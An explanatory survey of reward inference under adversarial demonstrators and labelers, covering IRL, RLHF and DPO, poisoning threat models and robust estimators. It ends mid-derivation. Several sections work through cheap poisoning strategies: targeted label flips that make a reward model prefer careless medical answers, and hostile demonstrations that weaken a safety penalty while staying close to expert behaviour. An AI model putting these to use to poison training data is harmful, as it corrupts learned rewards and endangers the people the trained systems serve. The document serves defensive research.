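# Inferring human reward when some demonstrators or labelers are adversarial

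## Reward inference and the ways its human data can be corrupted

Reward inference is the problem of working out what people want an AI system to do from their own behaviour or from the choices they make when asked. Designers use it because they can seldom write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is to clean a table. Someone would have to define the task as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple definition will often reward behaviour that leaves the table dirty. Designers therefore gather evidence from people. A demonstrator performs the task, and a labeler compares two attempts and picks the better one. Both are *sources* of data, as is any program that does the same job. An algorithm then fits a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, to their data. A second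 algorithm trains the system to score as highly as possible on that function.

Most designers of reward inference methods assume that demonstrators and labelers are sincere. They allow for mistakes, and sometimes for cognitive biases, but not for someone who wants the system to learn the wrong reward. How much that omission matters depends on how the algorithm infers a reward from behaviour.

### Learning from demonstrations

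The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and the action, and a reward for what happens. "Markov" means that the past matters only through the present state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and a trajectory is one run of states and actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the algorithm searches for a policy that collects a lot of it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior".

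*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) infers a reward from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh. It treats the road network as a decision process with more than 300,000 road segments as its states. Like the earlier *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng), it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a route, the features are the miles of each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn, and the weights represent how much a driver minds each one. Suppose the weights are −1 for a highway mile, −2 for a local mile and −0.5 for a turn. A route with four highway miles, one local mile and two turns has reward −4 − 2 − 1 = −7, and a route with four local miles and no turns has reward −8. The learner has only the routes the drivers took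 and must find weights that would explain them.

Many different reward weights can make the drivers' routes optimal. If every weight is zero, for example, all routes tie and any behaviour is optimal. To choose among the possibilities, Ziebart and colleagues considered the probability distributions over routes whose average feature counts match the drivers' average. They took the one with maximum entropy, which favours no route more than this match requires. On a network without chance events, it gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a later form of this approach as the most popular version of IRL at the time.

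The same exponential rule also serves as a model of an imperfect person. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that someone picks option c from a set C as

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), with the sum over every c′ in C.

A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational, and β measures how reliably she picks options with higher reward. Consider a driver who has three routes with rewards −7, −8 and −9. At β = 1, she takes the best route 67% of the time, the second-best 24% and the worst 9%. At β = 3, she takes the best route 95% of the time, and at β = 0 she picks at random.

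### Learning from comparisons

In a demonstration, C holds every trajectory the person could have produced. In a comparison it holds two, and at β = 1 the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two options have equal rewards, the model gives a 50% chance that a person prefers either one. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better option, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats another. They also describe their method as part of a wider family called assistance games, in which a human and a robot act together to maximise the human's reward. Jeon and colleagues point out that a demonstration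 rules out more candidate rewards than a comparison does, because the demonstrator has chosen it over many alternatives at once. Presumably, a single false demonstration is therefore also more useful to an adversary than a single false comparison.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the Bradley–Terry model to language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task, have it write pairs of answers to prompts, and ask labelers which answer in each pair is better. They then train a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to minimise the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly on the reward model,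 minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues propose, skips the reward model. The best policy for that last phase has a known form: the starting model's probability for an answer, times exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

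r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + λ log Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the trained model, π₀ the starting model and Z a rescaling factor that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers in a comparison share a prompt, so Z drops out of the difference. Engineers can therefore put the language model's own log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss and train on the labels directly. With λ = 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times likelier carries an implied reward 0.23 higher than an answer whose probability has not moved. In RLHF a false label bends a reward model, which later bends the language model. In DPO it acts on the language model at once.

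### Random error, systematic bias and hostile choice

The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models already contain random error, and Christiano and colleagues added more by assuming a 10% chance that a labeler answers uniformly at random. They did this because people slip at a constant rate even when the choice is obvious. Under that assumption, no label is more than 95% predictable, however large the reward gap. Random error is fairly easy to handle, because the mistakes largely cancel as more labels are collected.

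Systematic bias does not average out as data accumulates. A driver who overuses the highway because she never learned the back streets makes the same mistake every day, so more of her data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong weights. People who are still finding out what they like are also hard to model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats Boltzmann rationality as a model of someone's inability to optimise a reward, and adds a separate assumption for the learning itself. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) goes further, arguing that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain people's behaviour even when researchers know the reward, nobody can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone. It is debatable how much this matters in practice. The experiments in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) suggest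 that many known biases look enough like noise for a learner to cope by estimating the rationality parameter β instead of assuming it.

A hostile source chooses its data for the effect on the learner, whereas a biased driver isn't trying to mislead anyone. Hostile data therefore lacks the property that makes random error tolerable, which is that the mistakes occur regardless of their effect.

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 comparisons pair a careful medical answer with a careless one, and that honest labelers always prefer the careful answer. If 5% of all labels are flipped at random, about three of the 60 will be wrong. A Bradley–Terry model fit to 57 votes against 3 still scores the careful answer higher, by log(57/3), or about 2.9. An adversary who can also flip 50 labels, but chooses which ones, could flip 50 of the medical labels. The vote would then be 10 to 50, and the model would score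 the careless answer higher by log(50/10), or about 1.6. In both cases 95% of the labels are correct, so an estimate of the average error rate would not distinguish them.

Adjusting β does not help much either. A negative β can describe a source who reverses every choice, but it introduces a sign ambiguity, because the data would fit the opposite reward just as well if the honest and hostile sources swapped roles. No single β describes a source who is honest on 950 pairs and lies on 50.

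Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, make the same distinction between annotation errors and strategic flips, and they observe that earlier work on robust RLHF and DPO dealt mainly with random noise or shifts in the data. An estimator that withstands the worst possible choice of 50 flips will also withstand 50 random ones, so Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, can use one corrupted fraction to cover both attacks and noisy labels. Their guarantee must then assume the worst case even when the flips are random.

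### What an adversary may touch

To prove that an estimator resists attack, researchers must first specify what the attacker can do. They call this specification a threat model, and the results depend a good deal on which one they choose.

In Huber's contamination model, introduced in 1964, every data point is drawn from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the honest distribution, Q is a distribution the adversary chooses and ε is the corrupted fraction (*Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints*, 2023). Under the definition in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), the adversary may use knowledge of the algorithm and P to design Q, but the outliers are drawn independently and the adversary never sees the honest sample. With 1,000 points and ε = 5%, the number of bad points is 50 on average and could easily be 40 or 60.

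Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects the finished dataset and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it with anything. In the same example, the number of bad points never exceeds 50, but the adversary picks which honest points disappear. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) stresses that a Huber adversary, by contrast, can only add points. In the medical example, a Huber adversary who devotes every outlier to false medical comparisons leaves about 57 honest votes against 50 false ones, so the careful answer stays narrowly ahead, by 0.13. A strong adversary wins easily there because it can overwrite honest votes.

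Mandal and colleagues call their model a Huber model, but it is strong contamination because the attacker inspects the data before altering up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, including both labels and trajectories. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar rule to demonstrations, letting an adversary rewrite any fraction below one half of an expert's recorded state–action pairs. When data arrives in a stream, a model can also limit the timing of corruption. The adversary in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) may corrupt at most a fraction ε of the first t rounds for every t, so it cannot use its whole allowance at the start.

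A narrower rule for corrupting label data gives the attacker a fixed budget of flips. Yang and colleagues study an attacker who reverses up to K of N labels and leaves the prompts and answers unchanged, so ε is K/N. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers a learner that requests one comparison per episode. The adversary sees each true label before deciding whether to reverse it, so it never uses a flip on a label that random error has already changed in its favor. If the budget stays fixed as the dataset grows, the corrupted fraction shrinks and honest data can eventually outweigh the flips. More data does not have this effect when the adversary controls a constant fraction, such as 5%.

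These rules count data points, but a hostile person controls everything she submits. Under whole-source corruption, ε is instead the share of sources that are corrupted. One hostile driver among the 25 in Pittsburgh would be 4% of the sources, and a larger share of the miles if she worked long shifts. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired each compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for a task, so one hostile contractor could corrupt many comparisons. The worst case is a Byzantine source, which may send anything, knows the algorithm and colludes with others. Still, a hostile source cannot change anyone else's data, and if the records show who submitted what, the learner can check each source against the rest.

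Theorists tend to assume that the attacker knows a lot. In the contamination model of *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021), the adversary has full knowledge of the dataset and the learning algorithm. A guarantee against such an adversary also covers any attacker with the same powers who knows less. The defender gets little information, and in the set-up of Yang and colleagues it consists of the possibly attacked dataset and an upper bound on the number of flips, with no trusted data to check against.

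Attackers also differ in what they want. One may only want to make the learned reward worse, while a targeted attacker, as Yang and colleagues define it, picks the flips that move training towards a particular policy, such as giving careless medical advice. A bound that holds for every possible set of flips covers both. The two might look quite different to someone monitoring the system, though, because general damage should lower ordinary test scores, whereas a targeted attacker has a strong reason to keep those scores high.

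### The breakdown point

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Suppose nine drivers report how many seconds they would give up to avoid a left turn: 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. The mean and the median are both 10. If the driver who answered 12 reports 1,000 instead, the mean jumps to about 120 while the median stays at 10. A single liar can move the mean without limit, even among a million drivers, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. To move the median without limit, the adversary must corrupt five of the nine answers, because with four or fewer the middle value stays within the range of the honest answers. With many drivers, the median's breakdown point is one half.

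Standard reward inference relies on averages, which corrupted data can skew. Ziebart and colleagues match the drivers' average feature counts, and RLHF and DPO minimise losses averaged over comparisons. Liu and colleagues identify the same weakness in behaviour cloning, which also minimises an average loss, though it copies demonstrators' actions without inferring a reward. In their tests on a simulated hopping robot, behaviour cloning's performance collapsed as they raised the corrupted fraction of the data towards 20%.

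The analogy with a runaway mean fits comparisons less closely. Each label only picks one of two answers, and theorists usually assume bounded rewards, so nothing goes to infinity. Even so, the medical attack needed only a change of sign. An estimate can also go wrong without breaking down. With four of the nine drivers lying, the median can still move from 10 to 12.

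## Hostile demonstrations and estimators that resist them

Maximum-entropy IRL uses only one fact about a set of demonstrations, which is how often each feature appears on average. The algorithm begins with arbitrary reward weights, such as zeros, and computes how often each feature would appear if people chose their routes according to those weights. It then corrects each weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (average count in the data − expected count under the model).

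If drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, for example, the weight on left turns goes down. The algorithm repeats the correction until the two counts agree. When a fraction ε of the demonstrations is hostile, the counts it has to match are

μ_mix = (1 − ε) μ_honest + ε μ_hostile,

where μ is a list of average feature counts. Hostile demonstrations therefore enter in proportion to their number, and no step of the algorithm checks whether they are plausible.

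Even so, a small share of hostile demonstrations can do a lot of harm. Suppose drivers choose between a main road and a shortcut that is dangerous but otherwise just as good, and honest drivers take the shortcut 2% of the time. With no penalty for danger, the model predicts they will take it 50% of the time, so the algorithm raises the penalty. At a penalty of 2, the model still predicts 12%. The algorithm stops when the penalty equals the log-odds of avoiding the shortcut, log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9.

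Suppose 10% of the demonstrations come from hostile drivers who always take the shortcut. The observed rate becomes 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%, and the algorithm infers a penalty of log(0.882/0.118), or about 2.0. A vehicle that maximises this reward on the original roads would still avoid the shortcut. The error matters if engineers reuse the reward for a delivery task in which the shortcut saves time worth 3 on the same scale. The shortcut would have a net value of −0.9 under the honest penalty, so the vehicle would never take it, but the poisoned penalty raises the net value to +1.0, and the vehicle takes it on every trip.

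| Hostile share of demonstrations | Observed shortcut rate | Inferred penalty | Net value of shortcut in delivery task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 3.89 | −0.89 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 3.48 | −0.48 |
| 3% | 4.9% | 2.96 | +0.04 |
| 5% | 6.9% | 2.60 | +0.40 |
| 10% | 11.8% | 2.01 | +0.99 |

The attack needs little hostile data because honest drivers so rarely take the shortcut. If they took it 30% of the time, the same 10% of hostile data would only reduce the penalty from 0.85 to 0.53. Careful people seldom do dangerous things, so the penalties that matter most for safety are often the easiest to weaken.

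### An attacker who has to look honest

Hostile drivers who take the shortcut on every trip would be easy to spot. Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, studies an attacker whose demonstrations must resemble the expert's. The attacker knows the environment, the true reward weights w and the expert's behaviour, but can only contribute demonstrations. It looks for the policy with the lowest return under the true reward, among those whose average feature counts are within a Euclidean distance κ of the expert's.

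In the driving example with κ = 0.1, hostile drivers could take the shortcut at most 12% of the time. If they supplied 10% of the data, the observed shortcut rate would be 3% and the inferred penalty 3.5, so the delivery vehicle would stay on the main road. They would need to supply about 27% of the data to change its route, compared with just under 3% without that limit.

To find the worst policy within the bound, Alipanah searches over occupancy measures. An occupancy measure x_t(s, a) gives the probability that the attacker is in state s and takes action a at step t. The return and the feature counts are both linear in these probabilities, so the search becomes a convex problem that standard software can solve:

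minimise Σ x_t(s, a) φ(s)·w, subject to ‖Σ x_t(s, a) φ(s) − μ_expert‖ ≤ κ,

where φ(s) lists the features of state s. Further constraints keep the attacker within the rules of the environment. The probabilities must be non-negative and agree with the starting state, and the probability of being in a state must equal the total probability of having just moved there. Dividing x_t(s, a) by the total for that state and step gives the probability of each action, which is a policy the attacker can run to produce its demonstrations.

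This procedure makes the demonstrations as bad as possible, but what the attacker actually wants is a bad learner. Alipanah's theorem states that the two goals coincide. It assumes that the learned policy has exactly the mixed feature counts μ_mix. Since return is linear in the counts, the true return V then satisfies

V(learned) = (1 − ε) V(expert) + ε V(hostile).

The attacker cannot affect the first term, so its best strategy is to minimise V(hostile). If two policies' counts differ by at most κ, their returns differ by at most κ times the length of the weight vector w, so under this formula the learner loses at most ε × κ × ‖w‖.

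The assumption that the policy matches the mixed counts holds for the randomised policy that maximum-entropy IRL fits while searching for the weights. In the experiments, however, Alipanah takes only the inferred reward and trains a new policy to maximise it, and that policy need not match the counts. In the driving example, a policy that matched them would take the shortcut on 11.8% of trips, whereas a policy that maximises the inferred reward never takes it on the original roads and always takes it in the delivery task.

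Once the learner maximises reward, the demonstrations with the lowest return are not always the most damaging. Suppose there are two dangerous shortcuts at different junctions. Honest drivers take each of them 2% of the time, and each is worth 3 in the delivery task. The attacker supplies 30% of the data, again with κ = 0.1. To minimise its own return, it would take each shortcut about 7 percentage points more often than honest drivers do. The learner would infer a penalty of 3.15 for each and avoid both. If the attacker instead used its whole allowance on one shortcut, the learner would infer a penalty of 2.94 there and take it every time. The attack in the thesis may therefore be weaker than the best attack possible with the same powers.

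### What the attack did in two grid worlds

Alipanah's first test environment, CliffWorld, is a small grid in which an agent has ten steps to walk past a cliff to a goal. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping off the cliff, and −1 for every step. The expert is Boltzmann-rational. In each training set of 1,000 trajectories, hostile trajectories replaced some of the expert's. For comparison, Alipanah also mixed in trajectories from a policy that acted at random within the same similarity bound.

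Making 10% of the trajectories hostile reduced the trained policy's return about as much as making 50% of them random. In *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, a poster on the same work, Alipanah and Pant (2025) put the loss from 10% hostile data at roughly 10 points. They also found that requiring the attacker to match the expert's feature counts closely limited the damage, even when a large share of the data was hostile.

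The thesis's curves suggest that the harm from hostile data is roughly proportional to its share, although the thesis calls the effect of 10% hostile data disproportionate. Returns often fell in a nearly straight line as the hostile share grew, with no sign of a tipping point at 10%. At the loosest similarity bound, they fell from about 16 with clean data to roughly −80 when every demonstration was hostile, so a proportional effect of 10% hostile data would be a drop of just under 10 points. The attack is severe because each hostile trajectory is about five times as damaging as a random one.

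The theorem also predicts a straight line. This agreement is slightly odd, because the theorem's assumption does not hold for the trained policy. A policy that maximises reward should switch abruptly from one path to another as the inferred penalty crosses a threshold. Alipanah averaged the results over 30 random seeds, and the average would look smooth if the switch came at a different point in each run.

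The second environment, Four Rooms, gives the agent 50 steps to find its way through narrow doorways. Reaching the goal adds 1 to the score, a hazardous square subtracts 3 and each step again subtracts 1. The attack did less harm at most settings, which Alipanah attributes to the larger grid, the longer runs and the milder penalty. All three changed together, so the experiment cannot show which one helped. The similarity bounds are also hard to compare between the two environments, because feature counts grow when a run lasts five times as long. At the loosest bound, 10% hostile data still lowered the score by several points.

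Both environments are tiny, and Alipanah notes that the attacker's optimisation would be infeasible for the large or continuous state spaces that robots usually face. The attack also assumes knowledge that few real attackers would have in full. A less informed attacker could do no more damage than the best fully informed one, but the thesis does not measure how much less damage it would do.

Alipanah also tried to detect the attack by training a neural network to compress each trajectory into a short list of numbers, without telling it which trajectories were hostile. In Four Rooms, the expert and hostile trajectories formed clearly separate clusters. In CliffWorld, where the attack was most dangerous, they overlapped, so detection looked weakest there. Part of the difference may come from the attacks themselves. The Four Rooms test used similarity bounds from 5 to 300, although the poisoning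 experiments there never went above 30, while the CliffWorld test included attackers restricted to a bound of 0.1. Separate clusters are also not enough for a working detector, because the researcher coloured the hostile points in the plot, whereas a learner would have to determine which cluster to trust.

### Replacing the average with a median

If averaging is the weakness, one remedy is a statistic that a minority of the data cannot control. Liu and colleagues use one in Robust Behavior Cloning. Ordinary behaviour cloning trains a policy π to minimise the average of −log π(a|s), where a is the action the demonstrator took in state s. This loss is large when the policy gives the demonstrator's action a low probability, so a single absurd action can contribute an enormous loss and pull the policy towards that action.

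The method builds on the median-of-means estimator, which estimates an average robustly by dividing the data into random batches, taking the mean of each batch, and then taking the median of those means. A bad data point spoils only one batch, and an attacker has to spoil about half of the batches to control the result.

Robust Behavior Cloning applies this to the training loss and adds a second policy, π′, as a rival. Training repeats four steps:

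1. Shuffle the recorded state–action pairs and split them into batches of b pairs.
2. For each batch, compute the average loss of π minus the average loss of π′.
3. Find the batch where this difference is the median.
4. Using that batch, adjust π to reduce the difference and π′ to increase it.

In symbols, with ℓ_j for the average loss on batch j, the method looks for

π̂ = argmin over π of max over π′ of median_j [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)].

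The rival π′ provides a baseline. Some honest actions are hard to predict, so a batch can have a high loss without containing anything false. Subtracting a good rival's loss on the same batch accounts for this. π′ is chosen to increase the difference and π to reduce it, and each must come close to the expert's policy to do so. Liu and colleagues report that minimising the median loss alone can also work in practice, but their proof requires the rival.

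Liu and colleagues require the batch size b to be at most 1/(3ε), which guarantees that at least two thirds of the batches are clean. With 60,000 pairs and 10% corruption, each batch can hold three pairs, so the 6,000 bad pairs can corrupt at most 30% of the 20,000 batches. At 20% corruption, each batch can hold only one pair, so the method takes the median of individual losses. When ε is above one third, even a single pair exceeds the limit and the guarantee no longer applies, although the paper's definition of corrupted demonstrations allows any ε below one half.

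### How strong the guarantee is

The main theorem bounds the squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits:

average distance² = O(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ).

N is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ sets the probability that the bound fails. The distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions, so it never exceeds 1. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second, τ, is the value of the objective when training ends. It includes the remaining optimisation error and a term of order 1/b, which Liu and colleagues treat as order ε. More data does not remove the 1/b term if the corrupted fraction stays the same. At 20% corruption, where b is 1, this term is of the same order as the largest possible distance, so the theorem guarantees very little.

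Converting this into a bound on lost reward makes it weaker still. The loss is at most of order 1/(1 − γ)² times the square root of the expression above, where the discount factor γ shrinks a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,000. If each step earns at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in discounted reward, so the bound is informative only when the square root is very small. Ordinary behaviour cloning has the same multiplier, because one early mistake can lead to states the expert never visited, but if the data is clean, enough demonstrations can offset it.

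The published proof also appears to contain a gap. One step takes the factor N/b outside the logarithm of an expected exponential, which is like replacing the average of a power with the power of an average. For the numbers 0 and 2, the average square is 2, but the square of the average is 1. By Jensen's inequality, the replacement goes in the wrong direction for the lower bound the proof needs. Leaving the factor out avoids the problem, but the first term then becomes log(|Π|/δ)/b. Since b cannot grow with the dataset, this bound no longer improves with more demonstrations. The method may still work as well as the theorem states, but this argument does not establish it.

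Even a correct bound on the average distance would not stop an attacker from concentrating the damage in a few states. If 2% of the recorded pairs come from states near a cliff edge, an attacker who can rewrite 10% of the data could rewrite all of those pairs. The policy might then be completely wrong at the cliff edge and perfect everywhere else, and its average squared distance from the expert would be only 0.02.

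Liu and colleagues tested Robust Behavior Cloning on four simulated robots, using 60,000 state–action pairs per robot. They chose pairs at random and replaced the recorded actions, either with the extreme values −1 and +1 or with random values in between. On the hopping robot, the method's score barely changed as corruption rose to 20%, while the score of ordinary behaviour cloning fell sharply over the same range. At 15% corruption, the ordinary method stayed well below the expert's level even as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs.

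The robust method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's score as ordinary behaviour cloning did on clean data. That is a modest slowdown for the protection. However, the tests did not include an attacker who chose which states to corrupt, and the theorem is weakest against that kind of attacker.

### A weight for each demonstration

A learner can also try to identify and ignore false demonstrations. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 and learns the weights along with the policy. For any given weights, the method finds the policy with the highest entropy, or randomness, whose feature counts match the weighted average of the demonstrations. It then chooses the weights that minimize this entropy. The weights must add up to M, which the user sets to the minimum number of demonstrations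 she is willing to trust.

The idea is that a false demonstration contradicts the others and so makes the fitted policy more random. Suppose two demonstrators turn left at a junction and a third turns right. If all three count equally, the policy turns left two thirds of the time, and its entropy is 0.64 nats. If M is 2, the algorithm can reduce the entropy to zero by giving the third demonstrator zero weight.

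The method favors demonstrators who agree with each other, even if they are hostile. If the two drivers who turned left were hostile and the one who turned right was honest, the method would discard the honest driver. The method can fail this way even when hostile demonstrations are the minority. Suppose M is 3, three hostile drivers always turn right, and seven honest drivers each turn left on most laps but not all. The lowest-entropy choice is then to keep the three hostile drivers. To prevent this, the user must set M above the number of hostile demonstrations, so she needs some idea of how many there are.

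Hussein and colleagues tested their method on a 5 × 5 grid, where it gave zero weight to both random and adversarial demonstrations when it had two correct ones to compare them with. It could identify random demonstrations even when they outnumbered the correct ones, because random behaviour raises entropy whatever its share of the data, but it could not identify an adversarial majority. On two standard control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a jointed pendulum, it maintained its performance while correct demonstrations were in the majority. Once adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, neither it nor the other methods tested did better than a random policy.

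These tests also provide little evidence about careful attackers, because Hussein and colleagues count any demonstration that departs from the expert's optimal policy as adversarial, and none of their adversaries optimised its demonstrations against the weighting rule. The attacker in the Waterloo thesis, who stays close to the expert's feature counts, would presumably be harder to detect.

### Keeping the good parts of a bad demonstration

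Discarding a whole trajectory wastes data if the adversary altered only part of it. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) therefore cuts each trajectory into two or three equal parts and accepts or rejects each part separately. The learner trains one policy for each stage of the task on the accepted parts, and links the policies by matching the states where one stage ends to the states where the next begins.

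The method judges each part by comparing it with trusted data on two measures. The first is how much its states and actions overlap with those of a clean trajectory. The second is the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. A classifier trained on labelled examples combines the two measures and accepts or rejects the part. Since an unfamiliar trajectory may be a new way of doing the task well, the method reverses a rejection if the part earns nearly as much reward as the clean one.

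Dasgupta tested this on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. The attacks altered 30%, 60% or 90% of 1,000 clean trajectories, and 30%, 60% or 90% of the actions in each altered trajectory. Some attacks changed a continuous stretch of actions, and others used the reward gradient to pick which actions to swap. With 30% of trajectories altered, ordinary imitation still scored about 270. With 60% or 90% altered, scores usually collapsed, in one case to −549. After repair, every score was above 255.

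The repair's contribution is less clear. In 12 of the 18 tests with two-part trajectories and at least 60% of the set altered, the method rejected both parts. The repaired score in each of these was exactly 268.76, presumably because the learner had trained only on its trusted trajectories. In the other six tests, the method kept one part, and the repaired scores averaged about 270. Keeping the good parts thus added around 2 points to the score from trusted data alone. The benefit might be larger for a learner with only a handful of trusted trajectories, which is when repair would matter most.

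The classifier judged about 70% of partial trajectories correctly, and Dasgupta reports that it accepted fewer than 10% of the adversarial ones. Most of its mistakes were therefore rejections of usable data. When only 30% of the trajectories were altered, removing the reward check made it discard between half and nine tenths of the usable material in three-part trajectories. The classifier had also trained on the kinds of attack it later faced, and Dasgupta expects that a smart adversary would design new attacks to evade it.

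### Recovering a reward and not only a policy

Robust Behavior Cloning, Hussein's weighting and Dasgupta's repair all produce a policy without inferring a reward. A policy is enough for a robot that will repeat the demonstrated task, but it does not help much in the delivery example, where the engineers need to know how bad the shortcut is so they can weigh it against the time saved. Dasgupta's method also needs the reward as an input to check the demonstrations' returns, so a learner that could use it would not need to infer the reward.

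In 2014, Jiangchuan Zheng and colleagues proposed Bayesian IRL with sparse behaviour noise, a method that does recover a reward. As Hussein and colleagues describe it, the method gives each data point a hidden variable that sets how much the point counts, and estimates these variables with a procedure similar to expectation–maximisation. Procedures of this kind alternate between guessing which points are noise, given the current reward, and refitting the reward to the rest. Hussein and colleagues object that the method depends on task-specific prior assumptions, copes with at most 10% random noise, and cannot handle structured adversarial behaviour. They were promoting a competing method, but the last objection is plausible. "Sparse" noise means occasional slips, and hostile drivers who all take the same shortcut look more like people who prefer it.

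Alipanah's thesis suggests but does not test several ways to build the protection into maximum-entropy IRL itself, including giving less weight to outlying trajectories, or fitting separate rewards to different subsets of the data and looking for a consensus. The median-of-means from Liu and colleagues is an obvious candidate, since maximum-entropy IRL also minimises an average loss and uses its data in the form of average counts.

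In the driving example, the median would remove the hostile trips but also the honest shortcuts, whose 2% rate the learner needs to set the size of the penalty. With 10% hostile data, the rule for batch size allows three trips per batch. About 69% of such batches would contain no shortcut, so the median rate would be zero and the inferred penalty infinite. The same calculation would erase any rare but useful behaviour, such as swerving onto the verge to avoid a child, and the learner would conclude that it must never do so.

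Larger batches do not solve this. A batch needs around 50 trips to typically contain one honest shortcut, and at 10% corruption more than 99% of random batches of that size would include a hostile trip. Grouping trips by driver would work better, if the records identify the drivers. With 100 drivers who each supply 50 trips, ten hostile drivers affect only their own ten groups, and the median driver still takes the shortcut about 2% of the time.

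## How hostile comparisons change a learned reward

A labeler who compares two answers can only pick one as better, whereas a demonstrator can invent a whole route. The damage a hostile labeler can do depends mostly on which comparisons she answers falsely and whether she can also write the questions.

### Random flips and targeted flips

Suppose honest labelers prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fit to their labels puts the better answer ahead by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 10% of all labels then flip at random, the better answer keeps nine tenths of its 90% and gains a tenth of the other 10%, which makes 82%. Its lead shrinks to about 1.5. In general, if honest labelers prefer the better answer with probability p and a random fraction ε of the labels flip, the observed rate p′ satisfies

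p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the margin over an even split shrinks by the same factor for every pair, so the better answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. For example, an answer that would win 90% of the time without flips still wins 66% of the time when 30% of labels are flipped. With enough labels, the majority favors the better answer in every pair, but the learned reward gaps are too small.

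An attacker who chooses which comparisons to flip, as in the medical example, can reverse a preference with very few flips. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, of which 200 (2%) concern one topic, and the model learns this topic separately from the rest. Honest labelers split 180 to 20 in favour of the better answers. Flipping 80 of the 180, or 0.8% of the dataset, produces a tie, and one more flip reverses the learned preference.

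To reach a tie on a topic, an attacker must flip a share of the dataset equal to the topic's share times (p − 1/2), where p is the fraction of honest comparisons that favor the majority answer. Among topics of a given size, those on which honest people disagree most take the fewest flips to overturn. For a topic with 200 of the dataset's 10,000 comparisons, a tie takes 80 flips if the honest split is 90 to 10, but only 20 if it is 60 to 40. The outcome depends on the corrupted fraction within the topic, which is 40% in the first case and 10% in the second.

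Real reward models do not learn topics separately, so honest labels on similar topics would probably correct some of the error that flipped labels cause. An attacker might therefore need more flips than this arithmetic implies. However, a successful attack would also distort the reward on those similar topics.

### What one flip does to the gradient

In a simple version of DPO, an attacker can calculate before training begins how flipping a preference label will change the training gradient. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove this for log-linear policies in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. A log-linear policy gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ lists numerical features of the answer and θ holds the weights that training adjusts. Training moves θ against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

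For one comparison, let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let s be the probability that the current policy's implied rewards give to the recorded label. The gradient of the DPO loss on this comparison is −λ(1 − s)v, where λ is the weight on staying near the starting model. A flip swaps the two answers, so v becomes −v and s becomes 1 − s, and the gradient becomes λsv. The change is

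λsv − [−λ(1 − s)v] = λv.

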